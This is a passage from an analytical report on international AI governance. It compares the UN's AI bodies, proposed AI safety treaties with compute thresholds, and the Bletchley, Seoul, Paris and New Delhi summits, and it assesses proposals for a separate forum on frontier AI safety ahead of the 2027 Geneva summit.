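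This objection seems too strong for a panel that may not recommend policies. The United States may be more worried about what the panel's work could lead to, because the panel on climate science also began as an assessment body and its reports became the basis for treaty negotiations. Despite Washington's opposition, the panel has two American members and two Chinese ones, which is a modest advantage of appointing individuals instead of government delegates.

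The panel had published its first findings by the summer of 2026, including the estimate of how far the United States leads China in computing power. Its remit is broader than that of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and focuses on the risks of general-purpose systems. The two still overlap considerably, and a government that dislikes one report's conclusions may be able to cite the other.

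The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva in early July 2026. Switzerland's environment minister, Albert Rösti, told the meeting that AI governance must put people at the centre. He also called for participants beyond governments to have a real role, as reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Natorski, however, concludes that companies and campaigners may attend AI forums in large numbers, but states still control the agenda, the negotiations and what happens afterwards.

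The UN kept its two checkable promises. It had the panel in place within seventeen months of the Compact and held the Dialogue within twenty-two. The governments at Seoul did less well, as their plan for shared risk thresholds seems to have lapsed. But both UN promises were to create bodies, which is easier than restraining a developer. On the first test, China supports the UN's work, while the United States opposes it but cannot easily stop it.

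The UN's strengths are continuity and acceptance. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027 whoever governs the host country, and small states don't have to wait for an invitation. A universal body is probably better than any small group at spreading evidence and skills in testing to countries without AI developers. But a meeting of 193 delegations adds little to discussions of what a handful of companies in two countries may build, unless those two countries want to listen.

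### Proposals for an AI safety treaty

None of these forums has proposed limits on training frontier models, but researchers and campaigners have. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews their proposals. Its subject is narrow in the sense used here because it leaves out jobs, the environment and global inequality.

The researchers they review prefer an international agreement to national laws for three reasons. The supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance will probably need several governments to cooperate. Harm from AI can cross borders. And competing states may neglect safety unless their rivals are bound too. The last reason is stronger now than when the review appeared, because leading companies have since weakened their pledges to pause, citing their competitors.

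As a first filter, most of the proposals set a threshold of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, which can make them more dangerous. Compute also depends on physical chips that a few firms make, so it is easier to detect and count than skill or data.

The thresholds vary greatly. The table gives the lowest threshold in each proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI, alongside two government rules.

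| Proposal or rule | Threshold in calculations | Compared with the EU's |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | One ten-thousandth |
| Bilge | 10²³ | One hundredth |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | One tenth |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | The same |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10²⁵ | The same |
| President Biden's executive order, now revoked | 10²⁶ | Ten times |

Even Bilge's figure would have covered GPT-3, a 2020 model trained with about 3 × 10²³ calculations. Some proposals add higher tiers. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone has been able to download since July 2024. A government joining such a treaty now would have to forbid training models like those its companies already sell, so American or Chinese consent is very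 hard to imagine.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ calculations today would need only about 3 × 10²³ in five years, well below a limit of 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil therefore propose that the parties review the figure at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months. Under a consensus rule like the CCW's, one party could block every revision, so the voting rule might matter more than the initial number.

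Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic, "conditional" treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it found the risks unacceptable. States would therefore only have to agree that somebody should be able to stop frontier AI development if it proves too dangerous, without agreeing in advance that it is.

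It is hard to decide when that point has come. The review itself describes the testing of AI models as an immature science, and cites the British institute's own view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. A small change in how testers phrase a question can change the result a good deal. Luca Righetti, an AI researcher, points out that a model that cannot answer hard questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. He suggests starting from evidence that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial of whether novices do better with a model's help, and designing practical tests from there.

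Many cases would then depend on who bears the burden of proof. When tests are inconclusive, training could continue if inspectors must show that a model is dangerous, but would have to stop if developers must show that it is safe, as Miotti and Wasil want. Because current tests are so unreliable, a treaty that didn't assign the burden of proof would leave its most important rule to whoever ran the network.

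The conditional treaty would do much better on the second test than the Bletchley and Seoul texts, because inspectors can count chips and check whether an audit took place. Its obvious weakness is participation. The existing network of institutes does not include China, and its members test models mostly by agreement with the companies. Beijing would be very unlikely to let the network halt a Chinese training run. The present American government objected to a UN panel that may only summarise evidence, and it seems no more likely than Beijing to accept an order to pause.

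## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: the summits take on more subjects

While researchers were designing treaties that could halt a training run, governments at the AI summits spent less time on frontier risks. France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and India the fourth in February 2026, and both summits covered many more subjects than Bletchley or Seoul. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the Paris statement, but both signed the New Delhi one, as did China. Covering more subjects may make agreement harder, but it did not prevent the leading AI powers from signing in New Delhi.

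### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, rather than the AI Safety Summit as Britain had, and chaired it jointly with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives: wide access to safe and independent AI, less environmental damage from AI, and effective, inclusive global governance. The five themes were AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was not a separate theme, though it could come up under trust.

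France modelled the Paris summit on UN climate conferences, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet. More than 800 people had joined preparatory groups since the summer of 2024. A science conference and a cultural weekend preceded the summit, and its closing day alone had more than 100 side events, including a business day for companies and investors. More than 1,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), compared with about 150 at Bletchley.

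The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley and the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were both due by the Paris summit. Campos and Touzet complain that the hosts sidelined the report's 100 scientists and left the companies' promises out of the programme. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Campos and Touzet plainly wanted a different kind of summit, but they did find progress on risk management at the side events. A public review of the frameworks would have been awkward for France, because its leading developer, Mistral, had missed the deadline.

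Investment got more attention. France announced $112 billion for AI at the summit, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the AI race was "far from over". Governments trying to attract investors have little reason to dwell on AI's risks.

Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. He said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to the law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). His four priorities were to make American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI, and ensure that workers benefit from it. He also warned other countries against AI deals with authoritarian governments, apparently meaning China. He and President Emmanuel Macron largely agreed on opportunity but differed over rules,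 which Macron thought necessary.

### What the Paris signatories agreed

The English version of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six priorities, ranging from access and jobs to sustainability and international governance. In the one short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risks they undertook to keep addressing were those to "information integrity" (roughly, the reliability of what people read and see). They did not mention biological attacks, loss of control, or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready for this summit.

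Other parts of the statement were more concrete. Nine countries founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. A footnote in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists them as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The International Energy Agency was to run an observatory on AI's energy use, and it set 10 April as the launch date, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. Anyone could check whether the observatory opened on time, but most of the Bletchley Declaration can't be checked in this way. The statement included checkable promises despite the wide agenda, but none of them was about frontier safety.

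Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris declaration. China and India both signed. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that day that, according to the French presidency, others might still join, and Climate Action later counted 61 countries. The first list included 22 of the 28 countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The other six were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

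### Why two allies did not sign

Washington gave no official reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. News reports at the time mentioned American concern about the wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". The law firm Pinsent Masons also found the reasons unclear, but thought parts of the statement ran against the new administration's approach. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI as soon as he took office. Fear of strict rules on frontier models is an unlikely reason, because the statement contained no such rules.

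A Downing Street spokesman, quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), said Britain did not sign the declaration because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. He denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States. Two weeks later the minister Lord Vallance repeated both objections to Parliament in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Another minister, Feryal Clark, added in a March 2025 answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that Britain had tried to negotiate a better balance between opportunity and security. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on workers, so it evidently did not object to those subjects.

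Campos and Touzet thought Britain's refusal could mean that it was willing to defend what it had begun at Bletchley. That is possible, but the government cited national security, which can just as easily mean keeping an advantage over rivals as making AI safe for everyone. A footnote in the French version also limits the statement to civilian uses of AI, as at the earlier summits, so it was never going to cover some questions of national security.

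### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Abhishek Singh, one of its lead organisers, described three goals in *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, an article by the news site Transformer. The summit was meant to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation, present India as a provider of AI services to the world, and widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. Its seven working groups covered subjects including skills, science and energy efficiency. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that organises talks on international governance, worried that so many subjects would dilute what had started at Bletchley. He thought a good consultant would tell the organisers to push one subject, or perhaps two.

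Frontier safety was slightly more prominent in New Delhi than in Paris. Singh insisted that it remained "on the table", and Brazil and Japan led a working group on safe and trusted AI, which was to produce a shared collection of testing tools, the Trusted AI Commons, and a "global governance framework". But Singh thought the conversation had moved on since Bletchley because "the worst has not come true" in the past two years. Transformer points out that only a week earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

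The New Delhi summit was large, with at least 20 heads of state and government attending. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reports that it was open to far more people than earlier summits. Attendees noticed fewer of the top officials and executives who make policy. The openness still had some value for safety. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the AI safety field had done a poor job of involving poorer countries. Researchers from several of those countries planned to launch their own AI safety network at the summit.

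The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) contains the official text and a list of endorsers, including China, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and Iran. The list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Press reports give totals of 88 and 91 because countries joined at different times. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that there were 88 endorsers on 21 February and that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined afterwards. The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

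Every Bletchley signatory except Nigeria and Türkiye also signed in New Delhi. The number of African signatories rose from three at Bletchley to seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi. Judged by acceptance among outsiders, New Delhi had the best result of any AI summit so far.

The tradeoff was a very weak text. The declaration contains the word "voluntary" ten times, and the signatories merely "take note" of or "recognize" most of its initiatives. On security, they agreed that it was important to understand "the potential security aspects" of AI and to secure AI systems, partly through industry-led measures. The declaration does not mention frontier AI, misuse, loss of control, the safety institutes or the scientific report, and it never uses the words "safety" or "risk". The promised governance framework is also missing, unless it became the voluntary guidance note that accompanies the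 Trusted AI Commons.

Companies also made voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but of a different kind from those in Seoul. In one, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, frontier developers and Indian companies agreed to produce evidence on how people use AI, to help governments plan for its effects on jobs and skills. This evidence is useful, but the commitment doesn't limit what developers may build or release.

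### The four summits compared

| Summit | Subjects | Participants | Who signed the widest text | Undertakings that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, with one session on wider effects | About 150 people | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | A scientific report and another meeting in 2024 |
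| Seoul, May 2024 | Mainly frontier safety, with innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of ten countries and the EU by video; ministers and companies in Seoul | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China | Safety frameworks from 16 companies by the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public services, work, culture, trust, governance and energy | Over 1,000 people, from over 100 countries | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first, including China but not the US or UK | A public-interest AI platform and an observatory on energy |
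| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven pillars, including skills, access, science, growth and energy | Thousands of people, with at least 20 heads of state and government | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency on the embassy's list, including the US, UK and China | The Trusted AI Commons and other platforms, all voluntary |

The table partly supports the argument for a short agenda. Of the four summits, only the two that concentrated on frontier AI led to new commitments on frontier safety. The signatures do not follow this pattern. The United States signed at both narrower summits and one broad one, while China signed at both broad summits and one narrower one.

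Even the pattern in the undertakings could have other causes, because much else changed in the nine months between Seoul and Paris. France had its own aims as host, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, and Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain. Four summits are too few to separate these causes statistically, but the order of events and the wording of the texts help a little.

### The agenda, the host or the White House?

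Some evidence suggests that the broad agenda made agreement harder. A statement on frontier risks alone would probably not have needed the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", which reportedly troubled the American government. Each extra subject also gave some government another reason to refuse. But the Biden administration had already signed a declaration in Seoul that endorsed the UN's development goals, and inclusivity was on the agenda there too. The Trump administration later signed in New Delhi, where the agenda was at least as broad as in Paris.

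Safety got little attention at the Paris summit more because of France's aims than because of the number of themes. The organisers could have kept all five themes and still given the scientific report and the companies' frameworks an hour each on the main programme. The preparatory groups began meeting in the summer of 2024, several months before the American election, so Trump's victory cannot have widened the agenda. It may have made the hosts even less inclined to bring safety up, though Macron's interest in investment was probably enough to discourage them.

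The change of president is the most likely reason the United States did not sign in Paris. It had signed at both earlier summits, and the new administration arrived with openly different priorities. A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, still credited Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). France had already played down safety, but that did not win over an administration that disliked the rest of the text.

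The same administration signed the declaration in New Delhi, although its views on international rules had not softened. Kratsios repeated his rejection of global governance shortly before the declaration came out, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the signature as noteworthy for this reason and adds that Washington had already withdrawn from several multilateral organisations.

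The wording probably mattered to the United States. The Paris signatories mentioned human rights and gender equality and reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The New Delhi text includes none of this and instead promises respect for national sovereignty. The United States also had a commercial interest. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents American technology as the way for allies to obtain AI of their own, and a declaration about wider access to AI supports that message. Washington may also have wanted to please India. On this evidence, the Trump administration cares more about what a broad text contains than about how many subjects it covers.

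Britain's decisions are harder to reconcile with its explanations. It refused to sign the Paris statement, saying the text was unclear about global governance and weak on national security. The same Labour government then signed the New Delhi declaration, which is at least as weak on both. Either the government had lowered its standards, or the American decision not to sign in Paris had influenced it more than it admitted.

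China's decisions about which summit texts to support have little to do with the breadth of the agenda. It signed the general texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. It did not back the two most specific texts on frontier safety from the four summits. These were the testing plan at Bletchley, which Britain had meant for like-minded countries anyway, and the ministers' statement in Seoul, with its definitions of severe risk. A narrow forum that aimed for precise commitments might therefore have more trouble winning China's support than the broad summits did.

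A fair test of the short agenda would require a summit on frontier safety alone, held during the Trump administration, with both the United States and China invited. None of the four summits met all these conditions. Companies signed a call for AI security in Paris in November 2026, but that was not an agreement between governments.

### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss communications office's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safe use is broader than frontier safety and could include subjects such as chatbots for children and medical software. The office says the plan is open enough to accommodate new developments, so the organisers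 could still give frontier risks a large place.

The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025, and should know how to keep a scientific project going among many governments. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out any influence by sponsors on the agenda or the political outcome. The government wants partnerships and initiatives that last beyond the summit, but the announcement includes no permanent secretariat or procedure for reviewing what earlier signatories promised.

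Switzerland's environment minister, Albert Rösti, has said he wants "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue and intends to build on all four earlier summits, NDTV reports. The Geneva summit will be held back to back with AI for Good, a yearly UN event in the same city, which should make attendance cheaper for poorer countries. The preparatory meetings, called Road to Geneva, are open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

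Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who led the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, set out the approach in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026). He wants to use existing forums, look for gaps between them, and start where governments already share a view. He does not expect any single institution to govern AI, just as none governs engines. Thousands of separate rules cover engines and the machines they drive, and countries have harmonised the rules for aircraft more than those for cars. His comparison could support a separate forum on frontier AI, since aviation has its own specialised UN agency, though Schneider was not arguing for one.

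In the spring of 2026, the conference GenAI Zürich and the foundation ICT4Peace held a consultation that gives some idea of what Swiss participants want. It included a roundtable and drew 52 substantive written submissions. Their *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) reports that people were tired of summits that produced only principles. They wanted a few practical products, such as audit templates and pilot projects, with a credible way of following them up, and they did not want Geneva to become a universal treaty process. The consultation was not a representative survey and does not bind the government.

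The same consultation shows how hard it will be to keep the agenda short. Its list of priority areas includes open AI infrastructure, AI literacy, human rights and access for smaller states, but no separate entry for the misuse or loss of control of frontier models. Several participants also raised the military use of AI, which the earlier summits had left out. If the Swiss added it to the agenda, they would also take on the dispute that has occupied the autonomous weapons talks in the same city for twelve years.

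The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, and the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, has promised to work with the Emirati government, according to Swissinfo (2026). The Emirates do not seem to have published any priorities yet. Knowing two hosts in advance lets officials plan beyond a single summit. But the next two hosts were also known by the end of the Bletchley summit, and France still changed the agenda.

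## The case for a separate forum on safety and security, and the objections

The Geneva organisers could draw on an existing plan for keeping frontier safety on a crowded agenda. On 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a memo by Velasco and colleagues that proposed splitting the AI summits into two tracks. Its 30 authors, who didn't all endorse every recommendation, include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and two Google DeepMind employees. Another author, Duncan Snidal, co-wrote the 2001 theory of international institutions, in which every conjecture on scope supported a longer agenda.

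Lucia Velasco had already made a similar case on her own, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made another after Paris, but the three proposals differ. Velasco wanted the whole summit series to concentrate on advanced AI, with companies and civil society taking part and an agenda tied to the work of the safety institutes. The Oxford memo would keep other subjects but move them to a second track. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted safety and security to have processes of their own, outside the summits. Together they rely on roughly these premises:

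1. Only a few countries and companies can build frontier AI, so an agreement among them would cover most of the danger.
2. Rival powers share an interest in stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing it.
3. Rules for the most advanced models interfere less with national policy than rules for AI across society.
4. Technical experts can do most of the work, so less depends on trust between politicians.
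5. A mixed agenda weakens the results on every subject.

If all of this is true, states should agree more readily in a forum on safety and security alone. But a good working group inside a broad summit could also have few members, shared interests, light rules and plenty of experts. The case for a separate forum therefore depends mostly on the claim that mixed agendas make agreement harder.

### How few actors matter

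Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* is a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. One of them, Kyle Chan, points out that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the world's top models. Zheng Lefeng agrees but doubts that cooperation between two countries is enough. Governments can guard the rare materials that nuclear weapons need, but people can cheaply use, copy and adapt many AI models, so an attacker would choose the least regulated one.

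They are both right, but about different stages. A small group of governments has the most control before a developer releases a new model, when those governments can still influence its safeguards. Once anyone can download the model, no forum can recall it. Yet MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep open-source policy, export controls and access to American models out of talks between the two countries. That would make the talks easier to hold, but excluding open-source policy would leave out one of the main ways dangerous capabilities spread.

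Poorer states object that a small forum would leave them with no say over systems that could harm them. Swiss President Guy Parmelin, whose country will host the next summit, urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few big powers do not control the technology's future, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Qi Haotian writes in the Brookings collection that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled cybercrime and misinformation and less able to respond.

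Velasco and colleagues reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly, and that a small forum need not duplicate them. No country would lose its vote at the UN, but influence also depends on where the powerful countries bargain. If the United States and China settled the rules for frontier models elsewhere, a UN debate on those rules would matter less.

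### What rivals share and what they hide

Chan suggests that the United States and China could agree on common safeguards for what models tell people about cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Otherwise, someone refused help by one country's models could turn to the other's. The two governments could also warn each other about people who have tried to misuse models, and set up an emergency line, which would help if a criminal group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other.

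Zheng thinks such cooperation has an advantage over arms control because neither side has to limit its own AI development. Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese institute that convenes the dialogue with Brookings, also advises against tackling every aspect of AI governance at once. It suggests dividing the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems and systemic risks, and looking for common ground within those categories.

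The shared interest does not extend to all of "safety and security". Security includes protecting models from theft, and the suspected thief is often the rival power. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. American officials would be unlikely to tell Chinese officials how American companies guard their models. A forum with both powers would probably have to concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and leave most work on theft to allies.

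*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even joint work on safety could advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the rival opportunities to do harm. For example, tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon can involve information that governments keep secret for national security. But the danger varies with the subject. Two rivals can agree on what an incident report should contain without disclosing unrepaired software flaws to each other. The objection therefore rules out some of the more valuable subjects, but not the whole forum.

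David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects more generally in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) that the United States can neither trust China on AI nor verify what it does. This is a serious argument against a promise to slow down but a poor one against exchanging warnings, because a country that never receives a promised warning is hardly worse off than before, provided it did not rely on getting one. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the AP that a formal agreement might be near impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create political space just by acknowledging the risks.

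### Are narrow rules less threatening?

The Paris summit is mixed evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the Trump administration would object less to narrow rules. His RUSI essay mentions a Times report that the United States had stipulated that the summit statement not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The published statement left out existential risk but mentioned the environment and the UN, and the United States did not sign it.

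The report partly supports him, because a text on frontier safety alone would not have needed to mention the environment. But if the Times was right, the administration also disliked discussing the most extreme frontier risk. In early 2025, it would probably have preferred a forum on cyberattacks and biological weapons to one on losing control of AI.

China may find narrow rules more threatening than broad ones, because a limit on the most capable models could keep a country that is behind from catching up. A forum that discussed only restrictions would do little to reassure Beijing. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said the world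 must keep AI under human control but also opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security. Qi similarly makes compatibility with economic development a condition of cooperation.

A broader agenda would let the United States offer China something in return, most obviously computer chips, as developed countries offered concessions on ozone. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The talks made no meaningful progress. Even so, Carnegie thinks Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety commitments, and the Korea Times column argues that existential risks must not become bargaining chips.

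Caution is reasonable because China could keep the chips after abandoning its safety commitments. But opponents of trading chips for those commitments have little else to offer Beijing. Technical advice and better information about American risks are useful, but small compared with the chips China asked for. A narrow forum that rules out this trade will be limited to promises that both sides can make without compensation.

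Some of the forum's supporters openly accept this limit. The Carnegie Endowment considers mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" probably impossible for now and recommends that each country improve safety in parallel. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical best practices that would require no negotiation. The familiar complaint that small groups agree because they ask little of their members applies quite well to both proposals.

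Agreements that require little sacrifice from governments can still be worth having. An emergency line, for example, might prevent a government from retaliating against the wrong country. But if a narrow forum set one up, that would be very weak evidence that the same forum could limit the training of new models, which would require governments to give up something they want.

### What experts can do, and who chooses the harms

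The delegations at the 2024 Geneva talks were mismatched, with one side sending engineers and the other diplomats. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that starts with information that is easy to share and gradually moves on to political cooperation. It adds that the governments need outside help because they are still recruiting people who understand frontier laboratories. Velasco would give much of this work to the AI safety institutes, which could agree on a research agenda and common test methods so that ministers have something specific to discuss.

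Chinese experts have more to contribute than they did a few years ago. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the Beijing group Concordia AI cited by the Korea Times. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. These experts may therefore be able to say more about methods than about the models their own companies sell.

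Being able to estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon does not entitle experts to decide for everyone else which harms deserve a forum. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports on discussions held in February 2026 among researchers, campaigners and people who work with victims of online harm. Many participants, especially those from poorer countries, took safety to mean first of all preventing harms that already occur, such as discrimination by AI systems and misinformation. One participant spoke of a "tyranny of small differences", in which people agree that they want transparency and less harm but disagree on which harms to address first.

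Their disagreement also affects the argument for focus. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, likewise wants specialised dialogues alongside broad ones, starting with smaller problems on which people can agree more easily. But his examples include conferences on algorithmic fairness and on privacy in training data. A short agenda may suit any of these subjects, so a forum on frontier AI needs further justification.

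Velasco gave one reason for a separate forum when she wrote before Paris that no other major forum concentrated on advanced AI, while many dealt with AI in general. One can also argue that a catastrophe involving a frontier model would do more damage than most present harms and would be harder to reverse. Neither reason makes present harms less real. The organisers could avoid some of the quarrel by saying plainly that their forum covers particular dangers, not the whole of AI safety.

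### Do mixed agendas weaken every result?

Velasco argues against mixed agendas partly because leading countries and companies already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several yearly meetings on AI to attend. If the AI summits offer nothing distinct, these countries and companies won't send their top people. A long agenda also makes it harder for a host with little money to continue earlier hosts' work, and promises on unrelated subjects accumulate until nobody can keep track of them.

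Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that a mixed agenda would also increase tensions between people who care about extreme risks and people who care about inclusion or economic growth. Before the New Delhi summit, he advised against trying to steer it back towards Bletchley's goals. He thought such a mixture would at best produce watered-down results on every subject.

This goes too far, because broad summits have done some things well. The Paris summit did badly on frontier safety but fairly well on the subjects its hosts cared about, producing a platform for public-interest AI and plans for an energy observatory. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, written by a member of that summit's steering committee, credits the wider agenda with a week of events that involved thousands of people and hundreds of organisations. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) found a larger and more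 diverse group of participants in New Delhi.

Giving safety a protected place within a broad summit might be enough. Before the Paris summit, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggested that countries with expertise in AI security could pursue it in the French workstream on trust. This was sensible and required no new forum. But according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participating organisations had to hastily arrange presentations on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around Paris, and discussion of the scientific report took place in a back room.

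That episode is better evidence for a separate forum than the weak New Delhi declaration is, because the French hosts needed no new agreement to present existing work.

### The two-track design

Velasco and colleagues considered three possible agendas: the safety of advanced AI alone, advanced AI including its benefits, and advanced AI plus general subjects such as misinformation. They worried that the narrowest would seem too negative and that the broadest would draw the summits into disputes over matters like social media. They decided to keep the summits focused on advanced AI and to give its public benefits a separate track.

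| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | Public benefits of AI and its wider effects on society |
| Participants | A core group of countries, with the leading AI companies | A wider group that the host invites or the steering committee proposes |
| Who sets the agenda | A steering committee of Track 1 members | The host |
| Expected results | The main political declarations and agreements | Other initiatives and products |

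The proposal lists four possible criteria for joining Track 1: national AI capability, legal authority over companies that develop the most advanced systems, a concentration of experts, and AI rules in place or under development. Members would review the criteria periodically. The suggested members are Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU and five of its member states hold six of the 16 places, which is a lot for a region with few developers of the most advanced systems.

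The leading AI companies would take part in Track 1 because they build the systems. If countries wanted to reserve membership for themselves, companies could attend as observers. This may matter because a full member might be able to block a rule it disliked, while an observer could only advise against it. Awkwardly, two of the memo's authors work for a company that would gain a place. Still, the Seoul summit got its most specific promises from companies, and governments could not have made those promises for them.

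Track 1 members would choose hosts two years in advance by voting on bids from members in the region whose turn it was to host. The previous, current and next hosts would form a "troika" and plan together, following a multi-year roadmap that the steering committee would update. Under this system, France would have had to discuss its plans with an earlier host and with India. But the memo leaves each host with final authority over what its summit delivers, so a determined host could still neglect frontier safety.

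A small team would stay in place from one summit to the next, with additional staff from each host. The authors rejected two alternatives. Records and experience could be lost if each host handled nearly everything itself, and a fully independent secretariat would cost more and require difficult negotiations. The secretariat's location could also affect trust, they note, since China does not belong to the OECD.

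The forum would hold one main summit a year, plus an interim meeting for the core group. At the interim meeting, ministers and experts would check progress on earlier promises, discuss new scientific findings and prepare the next summit. The earlier pace of about two summits a year left little time to carry anything out.

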